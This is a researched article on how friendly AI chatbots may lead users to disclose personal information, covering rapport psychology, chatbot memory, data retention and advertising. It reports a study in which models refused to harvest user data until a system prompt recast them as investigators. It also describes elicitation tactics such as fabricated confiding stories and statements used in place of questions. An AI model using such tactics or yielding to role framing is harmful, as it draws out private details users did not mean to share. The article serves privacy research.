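# How friendly AI chatbots can lead people to reveal personal information

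## What it means to draw out personal information

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft documents and give advice in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fitting replies, which can be warm and curious as easily as curt. People tend to confide in listeners who seem to accept them. Privacy and computer security researchers now ask whether people do the same with a chatbot owned by a company.

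That question has three parts, which are easy to confuse. Does a friendly manner make users disclose more? Do assistants that companies train to please people draw out personal details even when no one has told them to? And how much disclosure is too much? Someone could answer yes to the first and still think the extra disclosure is harmless, or even useful.

### A letter about broken heating

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord about broken heating, and imagine the conversation going two ways.

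In the plain version, the chatbot asks for the address, a description of the fault, and the dates when the heating failed and when the landlord was told. The tenant gives the address, 4 Mill Court, and says the boiler has not lit since 3 November and the landlord has not fixed it despite a phone call on 5 November. The chatbot then writes the letter.

In the warm version, the chatbot says that a cold home is miserable and asks how the tenant is coping and whether anyone else is in the cold too. The tenant gives the same address, fault and dates, and adds that there is a six-year-old in the flat whose asthma gets worse at night. The chatbot says this must be frightening and asks whether the tenant is handling it all alone. The tenant says yes, since a break-up in September, and adds that an income of £1,700 a month leaves no money for electric heaters. The chatbot then writes the same letter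 as in the plain version, except for one sentence about the child.

| Item | Plain version | Warm version | Does the letter need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Disclosed | Disclosed | Yes |
| Fault | Disclosed | Disclosed | Yes |
| Dates | Disclosed | Disclosed | Yes |
| Child's asthma | – | Disclosed | Arguably: it may hurry the repair |
| Break-up | – | Disclosed | No |
| Income | – | Disclosed | No |

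*Self-disclosure* is telling another party something about oneself. Psychologists describe it by its breadth (how many topics a person covers) and its depth (how private those topics are). The warm conversation has more breadth, with six items instead of three, and more depth, because a break-up is a more private topic than a boiler. Two of the new items also concern other people, the child and the former partner, who took no part in the conversation.

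*Rapport* is a sense of ease, mutual attention and goodwill in a conversation, whether or not both parties feel it. This definition lets us say that the tenant was at ease without settling whether a chatbot feels anything.

*Elicitation* is conversational behaviour that causes someone to disclose what they would otherwise have kept to themselves, whether or not the speaker intends it. A single transcript can't establish that cause, because a tenant who tells a warm chatbot about their asthma might tell everybody. To show that the warmth drew out the disclosure, researchers have to compare similar people who talked to chatbots with different manners. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) did this by randomly assigning 502 participants to different chatbots.

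*Volunteered disclosure* is personal information that a user gives without being asked for it or led to it by anything in the conversation. If the tenant had mentioned the asthma and the break-up in the first message, both would count as volunteered. People volunteer a lot to chatbots, so a study that only counts personal details will overstate how much the chatbot drew out.

*Excess disclosure* is personal information beyond what the user's task needs, a standard close to the legal principle of data minimisation (collect only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose). Information that a chatbot elicits is not always excessive. A reticent tenant might mention the asthma only with some encouragement, and might get a faster repair as a result. Users can also disclose too much unprompted, as another tenant might by recounting a whole divorce to get a two-paragraph letter. The worry about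 friendly chatbots concerns information that is both elicited and excessive, which here is the break-up and the income.

### Four ways of learning the same fact

A chatbot can learn that a tenant has a tight budget because the tenant mentions it unasked or because the chatbot asks. It can also prompt the tenant to reveal it without a direct question, for instance by remarking that many single parents dread the winter bills. Or it can infer the tight budget from other details, in which case the tenant never discloses it.

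When a chatbot asks for personal information directly, a user can refuse or ask why the chatbot needs it. But users can't always tell whether the task requires an answer. *Power of Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that researchers built to obtain private information during ordinary tasks. Users often found its questions necessary and helpful, and one participant believed it was asking for more information so that it could solve the task better. Users described it as "polite", "patient" and "warm". These are recollections, and people are not always good judges of why they said something, but they suggest that users can mistake a polite question for one the task requires.

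Leading is harder to spot. One of the chatbots that Zhan and colleagues built had instructions to respond with empathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, validate the user's feelings and give assurances of confidentiality. None of these techniques is a question, though the chatbot also asked questions. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, suggest that the give-and-take of dialogue may itself increase the depth and breadth of what people disclose, compared with forms or search queries. This is only a plausible guess, because they studied companies' privacy policies and did not measure conversations.

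A chatbot can infer personal information without the user's cooperation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, class inference as a separate privacy problem because a model can work out someone's age or location from innocuous-looking material. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, give the example of an attacker who uses a model to guess people's demographics from their public posts. A chatbot that asked the tenant only for an address could still estimate the household's income from the neighbourhood.

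*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, who obtained their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to research. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. These shares are rough because a language model labelled the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data. The study also found that 84% of the notes had a direct basis in the user's own context. ChatGPT was therefore mostly recording what people had told it rather than guessing, which makes it important to understand what led them to share it.

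### Three kinds of intent

Most chatbots run under a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that shapes every reply. The operator (whoever offers the chatbot to the public) writes it, and the user normally does not see it. An operator can use it to set a name or a tone, or to collect data. Zhan and colleagues used system prompts to make chatbots collect personal information. The models refused when simply told to ask users for it, but complied once the system prompt gave them a role such as investigator or detective and described the job as building a profile. The method takes little expertise and no retraining. In this case, the operator wants the tenant's income and has told the chatbot to get it.

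A company may give no such instruction but still train its chatbot to be liked. In *preference training*, people compare possible replies and mark the better one. Developers often train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot to give replies that people are predicted to rate highly. If raters prefer replies that are warm and show interest in their lives, training makes such replies more common. As a by-product, the chatbot may ask whether the tenant is coping alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, and a company that sells advertising has less reason to mind if it does.

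*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) extends an established method for cataloguing privacy threats. Its entry on manipulation covers systems that tell people what they want to hear and avoid contradicting them, and it treats the resulting behaviour as manipulative whether or not it is intentional.

A friendly assistant may draw out personal information even if its operator isn't collecting data and its training didn't reward friendliness. A housing charity, for example, might run an assistant only to help tenants with repairs. When a tenant mentions a cold flat, the model may still ask about their children, because it learned from human writing, in which people often ask such questions. A lonely tenant may also take a plain "Anything else?" as a sign of personal interest.

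The tenant could give away the same facts in the same transcript with any of these chatbots, but the remedies differ. An investigator can demand to see a system prompt, and a developer can change what training rewards. The charity's assistant has no hidden instruction or reward to find, so someone has to measure its behaviour directly.

### Why the stakes have grown

One reason is the number of people who use chatbots. ChatGPT alone reaches 1.2 billion people each week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). With that many users, a way of speaking that draws out one extra detail in every hundred conversations would draw out a very large number of details.

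Another is *memory*, the feature that carries information from one conversation into the next. *PersistBench* (2026) explains that the system keeps a list of short statements about the user and, in the simplest design, gives the model the whole list with each new question. If the tenant comes back in spring for a recipe, the model's input may include the asthma and the break-up.

Users once mostly had to ask ChatGPT to remember things. When its memory launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that goes through past chats and writes the memory without any explicit request. The company introduced it in April 2025 and greatly expanded it in 2026. Even among the individually saved notes that Dash and colleagues studied, 96% followed no request that they could detect. They searched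 for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some requests phrased differently, but it would take a great many to change the result substantially. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information, yet 35% of the participants had something about health in their saved notes.

Chatbots are also becoming *agents*, programs that act on the user's behalf, such as by reading and sending email or making purchases. Mireshghallah and Li point to the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude bring in data from a user's other accounts. A chatbot with access to the tenant's inbox could learn about the break-up without asking. It could also pass on what the tenant had confided in a message to the landlord or a shop.

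### What happens to a disclosure afterwards

The companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store conversations for varying periods and may keep flagged ones longer, ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported. Mireshghallah and Li write that in September 2025 Anthropic went from keeping consumer chats for 30 days to keeping them for five years unless the user opted out of training, and that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down could preserve a conversation for up to ten years. OpenAI warns in its help pages that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

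The company may then train its models on what a person reveals. King and colleagues compared Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to use chats for training by default. People may also read the chats. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

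Advertising is a newer use. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see, so someone who chats about hiking might get ads for hiking boots. It excludes some topics from ad selection, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Under those exclusions, the child's asthma could not affect which ads appear, but the break-up and the tight budget could. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 on its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current conversation helps to determine the ad, as do past chats and memory if the user has switched on personalisation. Advertisers do not see the chats, and the company keeps ads away from conversations about health.

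Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reported that the Spanish research institute IMDEA examined nine chatbots and found that six passed chat titles or links to outside tracking services. A title such as "Heating letter, child with asthma" reveals a fair amount by itself. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active.

Courts can also order AI companies to hand over chat logs. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations and others suing it over copyright. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), one of the judge's reasons was that users had provided their data voluntarily. In that sense, all six of the tenant's items count as voluntary, however the chatbot obtained them.

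On 3 December 2026 a judge in California went further and ordered the release of one person's chats to the public, with narrow exceptions. The user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The company invoked the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but failed to show that it applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The case is extreme, and no person or body from British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat the tenant.

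Finally, conversations can be leaked or stolen. Mireshghallah and Li report that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and that over 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details turned up on dark-web markets. Anyone who buys a working login can read the account's chat history.

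## How rapport leads people to disclose to one another

Most of what psychologists know about confiding comes from conversations between people, and much of it is decades older than chatbots. *Social penetration theory*, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes how two people get from small talk to secrets. It compares a person to an onion, with outer layers that hold what someone would tell almost anybody, such as their job or favourite films, and inner layers that hold fears, painful memories and feelings about themselves. As two people grow closer, they cover more topics and go deeper into each. They usually broaden the range of topics first, because mentioning a new subject is easier than saying something private about an old one.

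In this theory, people keep weighing the benefits of telling more, such as sympathy, against the risks, such as embarrassment. A kind response to a small disclosure makes a larger one feel safer, while a cold response can make people share less. The tenant in the warm conversation showed this pattern within a few messages, mentioning the child's asthma, receiving sympathy, and then disclosing the break-up.

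Closeness is one of several things that lead people to disclose personal information. In a well-known exception to the theory, people sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they have never told their family, because they don't expect to see the stranger again.

### Liking and disclosure

Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller (1994) pooled decades of studies on self-disclosure and liking and found three effects that people tend to merge when they talk about "opening up". People disclose more to those they already like, they are liked more when they disclose, and they come to like those they have disclosed to.

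| Effect | Average size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| People like those who disclose to them | 0.28 |
| People disclose more to those they already like | 0.72 |
| People like others more after disclosing to them | 0.32 |

*d* is the gap between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.72 means that the average person talking to someone they like discloses more than about three-quarters of the comparison group. For a *d* of 0.28, the figure is about 61%.

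A friendly chatbot would rely mainly on the largest effect, people's tendency to disclose to those they like. The other two effects suggest that disclosure could lead to more disclosure, as someone who likes the listener says something private and then likes the listener more for having said it. This loop is an inference, because the meta-analysis measured each link separately. The effect sizes also varied with study design and the type of disclosure.

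### The 36 questions

Aron, Melinat and colleagues, in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), tried to make strangers feel close in 45 minutes. They put students from a large psychology class into 50 pairs and gave each pair one of two packs of 36 questions and tasks. One pack began by asking whom you would invite to dinner and worked up to asking when you last cried in front of someone. The other covered small talk, such as haircuts and the merits of artificial Christmas trees. Both partners answered every question they reached. The researchers moved everyone on to the next 12 questions every 15 minutes, so that even slow pairs got to the most personal ones.

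The students then rated how close they felt to their partners on seven-point scales. Those given the personal questions averaged 4.06 and those given small talk averaged 3.25, a difference (*d* = 0.88) that is large by the standards of psychology. In two further experiments, Aron and colleagues found no detectable effect on closeness from partners agreeing on important issues, expecting to like each other, or knowing that closeness was the aim. The experiments could have missed small effects, but the personal questions seem to have been the main cause of the added closeness.

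This experiment mainly tested whether disclosure makes people feel closer, although it is often cited as proof that closeness makes people disclose. The researchers told the students what to disclose and measured how close they felt afterwards, but not how much they disclosed. The personal pack also told partners to compliment each other, which may account for some of the closeness they felt. Aron and colleagues doubted that this closeness included loyalty or commitment.

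Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends?*, used the same two packs with 286 pairs of students and did ask about disclosure. Each pair talked for 36 minutes, either in person or by text message, which is closer to how people use chatbots. On a nine-point scale of how deeply they had disclosed, the texting students averaged 5.43 with the personal questions and 4.28 with small talk. In person, the averages were 6.81 and 5.04. Texting may have held people back simply because typing is slow and every pair had the same amount of time.

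People given personal questions predictably reported giving more personal answers, but their willingness to answer at all is important. A printed list of questions was enough to get strangers to discuss deeply personal matters, even though some were typing to someone in another cubicle. The personal questions did not clearly make them more eager to see their partners again, so a person can disclose a good deal without forming a lasting attachment. Researchers have since run the procedure with an AI as one of the partners.

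### Does it help to start gently?

Aron's questions gradually become more personal, in line with social penetration theory. In *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers* (2026), 124 people reported deeper disclosure with each successive set of questions. But each set also called for more personal answers than the last, so this result can't show whether starting with less personal questions helped people disclose more.

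*Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of questions affects how much people disclose. In the study, 1,276 people in Britain received an online questionnaire with 18 questions, on matters from shopping to medical conditions and sexual partners, and could decline to answer any of them. People who got the mildest questions first answered 93.9% of the questionnaire, compared with 89.8% for those who got the most invasive questions first and 91.4% for those who got a random order.

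The difference is real but small, about three-quarters of one question per person. Most people answered nearly every question regardless of order, which left little room for a gentle start to increase disclosure. An earlier study had found the opposite, that people admitted more when the most intrusive questions came first. A gentle start probably helps somewhat, but it does not reliably get people to disclose.

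Themistocleous and colleagues also told some participants that nearly everyone else had answered a question, and told others that most people had declined. The first group answered 94.0% of the questions and the second 89.4%. The order of the questions and a remark about other people changed how much participants disclosed, even though a questionnaire has no warmth. If a warm chatbot also asks easier questions first, or mentions that many people feel the same way, researchers have to separate the effects of doing so from the effect of its warmth before they attribute the extra disclosure to rapport.

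### Taking turns

*Reciprocity* is the tendency to answer a disclosure or a kindness with a comparable one. Psychologists offer several explanations. A disclosure may signal that the speaker likes and trusts the listener, who then responds in kind. People may also find an unequal exchange uncomfortable, or they may be following a social rule that disclosures should be returned.

Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *Taking turns*, tested whether taking turns disclosing helps strangers build rapport. Some pairs took turns asking and answering questions in two conversations. In other pairs, one person disclosed while the other listened, and they swapped roles for the second conversation. By the end, both members of every pair had disclosed, but the turn-takers liked each other more, felt closer and more similar, and enjoyed themselves more. These differences appeared after the first conversation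 and remained after the other pairs swapped roles.

A follow-up, *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions* (2015), also found more attraction between turn-takers, especially after the first conversation. In *Trusting strangers* (2024), people who met online showed more trust when they took turns. These experiments measured liking and trust, but the worry about chatbots is about what people reveal. The findings bear on that worry only if liking leads to disclosure.

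Liking someone sometimes fails to make people disclose more to them. *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* (2017) had friends or strangers disclose to each other by text. People often attributed their partner's disclosure to the relationship, thinking, for example, "they told me because they trust me". Those who did so liked their partners more, but this did not lead them to disclose more in return. So a chatbot that confides in users could become more likeable without getting them to reveal more.

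Revealing too much too soon can also discourage the other person from disclosing. In *Disclosure Reciprocity and Its Limits* (1978), Richard Archer and John Berg examined why people stop matching a stranger's confidences when these become very intimate. They pointed to *reactance*, the urge to resist when something threatens one's freedom to choose. A stranger who describes a breakdown within minutes of meeting puts the listener under pressure to offer something equally private, and the listener may say less instead. This reaction gives people some protection against clumsy attempts to draw out personal information, but less against a speaker who goes slowly enough that no single step feels like pressure.

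Whatever the speaker offers must also be relevant to the question. Themistocleous and colleagues put a statement before each question in some versions of their questionnaire. For a question about foreign travel, the relevant statement was that the company wanted to send suitable offers, and the irrelevant one was that it operated in 17 countries. People who read relevant reasons answered 93.3% of the questions, compared with 90.9% for those who read irrelevant facts and 92.0% for those who read no statement. This suggests that people were responding to the explanation more than repaying a favour.

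Finally, rapport affects some people more than others, so an average effect will be too high for some and too low for others. In Aron's experiments, pairs whose members tended to avoid depending on others felt less close than other pairs, though all the pairs had the same questions and the same amount of time.

### People who elicit for a living

Some counsellors talk about themselves to encourage clients to discuss difficult things. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* combined 53 studies that compared counsellors who did this with counsellors who did not. Clients, or people playing clients, thought better of the counsellors who disclosed and rated themselves more likely to confide in them. It helped if the counsellor revealed some similarity to the client or described a bad experience. But Themistocleous and colleagues note that what people say they would reveal often differs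 greatly from what they do reveal, which is why the researchers counted actual answers.

Police interviewers want people to give them a lot of information, and they want it to be correct. Researchers can check both by showing people a film and then questioning them about it. Roger Collins, Robyn Lincoln and Mark Frank (2002) did this with interviewers who were friendly, neutral or abrupt. People questioned by the friendly interviewer recalled more correct details than the others, and no more incorrect ones.

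Rapport can also make what people disclose more accurate. For *A Comfortable Witness Is a Good Witness*, Jonathan Vallano and Nadja Schreiber Compo (2011) showed 111 students a film of a staged crime and gave some of them false information about it. The interviewer then built rapport with some students before questioning them. A smaller share of what these students reported was wrong, and they repeated less of the false information, particularly when the questions were open-ended.

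Both experiments support building rapport when interviewing witnesses, but these witnesses had nothing to hide and were just trying to remember. The tenant knows what the household earns and is deciding whether to say so. An interviewer's friendliness might help someone concentrate on recalling a film without making them more willing to reveal a secret.

Researchers have studied the *Scharff technique*, named after Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War. The prisoners expected threats and had orders to say very little. Scharff chatted with them in a friendly way and gave the impression that he already knew almost everything. He often stated something and let the prisoner confirm or correct it, instead of asking a question. When he heard something new, he showed no particular interest.

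Simon Oleszkiewicz, Pär Anders Granhag and Sebastian Cancino Montecinos (2014), in *The Scharff-Technique*, tested a version of this on 60 people who played informants. Each learned details of an imaginary terrorist plot and had to reveal some of them, but not too much or too little. The researchers compared the Scharff technique with a direct approach that used open and specific questions. Informants interviewed with the Scharff technique revealed more new information, and more precise information. They also underestimated how much they had revealed, while those interviewed with the direct approach overestimated it.

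People may see no harm in confirming a fact they think the interviewer already knows, and they may not notice they are disclosing something when they haven't been asked a question. A chatbot could have a similar effect by remarking that many single parents dread the winter bills. A tenant who replies "tell me about it" has suggested that they are one of those parents, without feeling questioned.

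The technique combines a friendly manner with apparent knowledge, statements in place of questions and a show of indifference. The experiment tested these together, so its results can't be attributed to friendliness alone. The apparent knowledge may matter more than the friendly manner. The informants were also acting, with little at stake if they said too much.

### Pretexts and false romances

*Social engineering* is deceiving people into giving up information, access or money. One common form is *pretexting*, in which the deceiver invents an identity and a reason for asking. In 2006 it emerged that investigators looking for the source of boardroom leaks for Hewlett-Packard had obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them to phone companies.

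A pretext needs little rapport. A phone company employee who hands over records may feel no affection for the caller and may only believe that a customer has a right to them. This fits the findings on stated reasons, in which a relevant explanation made people slightly more willing to answer even though they could not check whether it was true. Feeling at ease is also a poor guide to safety. Themistocleous and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people confessed more, including to incriminating acts, on an unprofessional-looking website that invited them to find out how bad they were than on an official-looking one that appeared more trustworthy.

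Romance fraud depends heavily on rapport. The fraudster invents a person, finds someone who is looking for a partner, and keeps in touch for weeks or months before asking for money. Language models can now help run these conversations. The fraudster shares the invented person's hopes and troubles, and the victim shares real ones in return. The fraudster can then use what the victim reveals to make later requests more persuasive or to blackmail the victim.

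Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan (2016) interviewed victims of romance fraud and found that for most of them, losing the relationship hurt more than losing the money. Some described the loss as a death. The interviews can't establish how much attachment contributed to what victims disclosed, because we can't know what the same people would have told a colder fraudster. But they show that people can become deeply attached to someone who does not exist. To reciprocate a disclosure, people only need to believe that the other party has confided in them. This is relevant to chatbots, which can produce a confiding remark without having had the experience it describes.

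### Willingness, accuracy and awareness

Rapport could make people more willing to talk, make what they say more accurate, or make them less aware of how much they have said. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Witnesses can make fewer mistakes without revealing anything they meant to keep back. Someone may confide more freely in a counsellor while fully aware of how much they are revealing, and an informant can reveal a new fact while believing it was already known.

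Deception can also keep people from knowing who receives their information. The phone company employee knew which records had gone out, but not who had received them. A romance fraud victim may remember everything they confided and be wrong only about who they were confiding in.

If warmth only makes the tenant more willing to mention a £1,700 income, they can still decide afterwards that they said too much and delete the chat, but they have no reason to do so if they don't notice having mentioned it. Police interviewers hope for accurate answers, but accuracy can make disclosure more harmful to the tenant, because a correct income is more useful to an advertiser or a thief than a wrong one. Researchers can measure how much people disclosed by counting personal details in chat transcripts, but they have to check the facts to learn whether the details were true, and ask the users whether they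 knew they had given them away.

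## Why people open up to machines

People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and failing marriages, even though a chatbot has no secrets to share in return. Researchers have three main explanations. The *social-response explanation* is that people apply the habits of human conversation to anything that talks, so they confide in a friendly chatbot for much the same reasons they confide in a friendly stranger. The *non-judgement explanation*, by contrast, is that people confide in a machine because they think nobody is there to disapprove. The *usefulness explanation* is that people disclose personal information because a chatbot seems to understand their situation and to help more when they tell it more.

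These explanations can all be true, even of one person in one conversation. But they lead to different predictions about what people would disclose if a company made its chatbot sound less human.

The best-known experiments on why people open up to machines date from before 2025. The researchers often used scripted programs or had a hidden person type the machine's replies, and few participants had ever had a long conversation with a computer. Such experiments can show that an effect exists, but not how large it is among people who use ChatGPT every day.

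### Treating a computer as company

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that *computers are social actors*, meaning that people are polite to computers, stereotype them and return their favours, much as they do with one another. According to the theory, people do this out of habit, so it applies even to users who know they are talking to a machine and would deny that it has feelings.

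In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested whether people would reveal more to a computer if it first displayed information about itself. Participants answered personal questions on a computer, and in one version each question followed a fact about the machine. For example, participants read that the computer was rarely used to its full potential because most users never need its full speed, and were then asked about their biggest disappointment in life. People were more likely to reveal intimate things when the facts about the computer came first and when the questions became personal gradually. A second experiment suggested that such exchanges can also change how consumers behave afterward, which gives companies another reason to encourage them.

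Moon's computer had no face or sympathetic tone and was presented only as a computer. The strong reciprocity found between people evidently extends to partners with very few human qualities.

Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people keep opening up to a chatbot that talks about itself. For three weeks, 47 people talked to one of three versions of a chatbot, which made small talk about things like favourite holidays before asking sensitive questions. During the small talk, one version described deep feelings and past experiences of its own, another described fewer and milder ones, and the third described none. People who used the first version gave deeper answers to the sensitive questions throughout the study. With about 16 people per version, the size of the effect is uncertain, but novelty is an unlikely explanation because the effect lasted three weeks.

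In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo describe a 2025 study of two chatbots that asked students about academic stress. The chatbots were identical except that one shared worries of its own before asking. Students who talked to that one named the causes of their stress more concretely. Stress scores drawn from their conversations also agreed slightly better with a standard questionnaire (0.94 against 0.86, counting scores within one point as agreement), so the extra detail seems to have been informative.

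Language models can now make up a personal story to suit each user. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, built a chatbot that asked people about a career worry and then took on the life story of someone who had overcome a similar one. Its users reported more rapport than people whose chatbot had no life story. Those whose chatbot only made brief remarks such as "I've felt that too" fell in between. Users had chosen the chatbot's character from five options, which may have made them like it more. The study measured rapport, not disclosure, but the chatbot had to learn about a user's worry before it could invent a matching story, so here disclosure came first and led to the rapport.

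### What the AI's openness and the label each did

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. The studies used a shortened, written form of the 36-question procedure. Participants answered eight questions, reading a partner's answer to each one after giving their own. The questions were either small talk or "deep talk", such as describing a treasured memory.

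The partner's answers were all written in advance, so none of them responded to anything the participant wrote. Real students wrote some, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that is now well out of date, wrote the rest in the voices of six invented students.

In the first study, the researchers told all participants that their partner was human. After deep talk, participants felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale). After small talk, there was no clear difference.

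The AI's deep-talk answers also revealed more about the speaker than the real students' answers did. Kleinert and colleagues scored this by the share of words about the self, emotions or social life, and the AI's characters averaged 38.0, compared with 32.3 for the students. Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores. Their own answers scored slightly higher when their partner was the AI (34.8, compared with 33.3), and also scored higher when their partner revealed more.

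The researchers conclude that the AI's openness encouraged participants to open up in return and made them feel closer. This explanation is likely and fits the results of Moon and Lee, but it is not certain, because the researchers did not vary openness by itself and the AI's answers may have been more appealing in other ways. The link was also weak, as a partner's score accounted for only about 3% of the variation in participants' scores.

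Word counts are also a crude measure of how much private information people reveal. A tenant who writes "I love my family and I feel sad" would score highly, while one who writes "£900 of rent arrears since June" would score very low.

In the second study, some participants read that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, and either label could be false. Those who believed they had an AI partner felt less close to it (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote about 8% less. They still grew closer to their partner during the conversation, and the share of self-revealing words was almost identical in both groups. This suggests that the AI label led people to write a little less, but not less personally.

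The paper's full title adds "but only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Kleinert and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labels in the AI's advantage over the real students. They did show that people feel less close to any partner they believe is an AI.

This result does not fit easily with the strongest form of the social-response explanation. If people responded to social cues purely out of habit, the label should have made no difference, because the words on the screen were the same. Habit seems to explain part of the response, and people's beliefs about their partner seem to adjust it.

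### Nobody there to disapprove

People often keep their problems to themselves because they worry what others will think or don't want to be a burden, as Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* explains. Talking to a machine might remove both worries.

Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested whether people disclose more when they think they are talking only to a computer. They recruited 239 adults for a simulated clinic appointment, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. An animated interviewer on a screen asked about their health. Some participants believed that a computer ran the interviewer, and others that a person controlled it. USC Today reported that those who believed no human was watching were more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones. They also said they were less afraid of disclosing. Lucas and colleagues attributed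 this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had either a person or software operate a virtual interviewer, and separately varied which they told participants was in control. They found that participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less resistant to disclosing personal information and less concerned with making a good impression. Whether a person or software was actually in control affected only how usable participants found the system.

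The experiment by Lucas and colleagues is good evidence that people hold back when they have a human audience. It doesn't show that a cold manner helps, because the interviewer looked and behaved like a person for every participant, and its designers meant it to be supportive. Users of commercial chatbots may also be wrong to believe that they have no human audience, since companies' reviewers can read some conversations.

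Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) compared confiding in a chatbot with confiding in a person. A person typed the replies in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot. Participants talked either about their feelings or about facts. Talking about feelings helped them as much when they thought their partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person.

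If people benefit as much from confiding in a chatbot as in a person, they have a reason to confide in a chatbot again, but this does not show that they confide equally in both. In a dissertation, Ho (2018) found that people disclosed differently depending on whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person, even where other outcomes did not differ.

One small experiment contradicts the non-judgement explanation. Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, introducing one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. If fear of judgement were the main thing holding people back, they should have written more to D12.

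The difference in topics may explain why these results conflict with Lucas's. Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about topics such as work, social life and personal goals, where few people fear disapproval. People are more likely to feel ashamed when answering a clinic's questions about mental health. Word counts also don't fully measure how much people opened up, because the shorter answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions.

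### Understanding and help

In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots for therapy or companionship, among other things. Almost all regarded a chatbot's empathy as simulated, and most said a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them.

Almost all interviewees reported telling chatbots more when they perceived empathy. They valued abilities they thought a chatbot really had, such as understanding a situation in depth, remembering what they had said and giving good advice. One interviewee, who had talked at length about a father's death, said the chatbot used earlier conversations to explain why the grief made sense. Another said a chatbot had identified reasons for certain feelings that the user had never mentioned, which made it easier to open up about the past.

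If these accounts are right, telling a chatbot personal things could lead people to tell it more. A chatbot with a memory can show more understanding of someone who has already told it a lot, and that understanding could encourage them to reveal more.

Most of the interviewees wanted little or no empathy from a chatbot when they were looking up facts or getting work done. A few felt manipulated when a chatbot botched a task and then sympathised with their irritation instead of fixing the problem, and one said this made them less open. People seem to disclose more to a sympathetic chatbot if it also helps them, and to become suspicious if it offers sympathy instead of help.

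Cao and colleagues infer that an empathic chatbot can endanger privacy without seeming human. Their interviews show that people can confide in something they believe doesn't care. It is less clear that they do so because the chatbot is useful, since the interviews also support the other two explanations. One participant could share more with ChatGPT because telling things to a computer program isn't embarrassing. Another valued the "human" element and would be less willing to discuss trauma with a chatbot that felt robotic. A few gave a fourth reason: they assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data.

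Asking people about their motives also has the usual problems. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot, so their sample left out anyone who found chatbots cold but confided in them just as much. People also can't reliably report what they would have told a colder chatbot. Nass and Reeves would have predicted these answers, since they argue that people respond socially to machines while denying that they do. People may prefer to say they confide in a program because it gives good advice, which sounds more respectable than saying it was nice to them.

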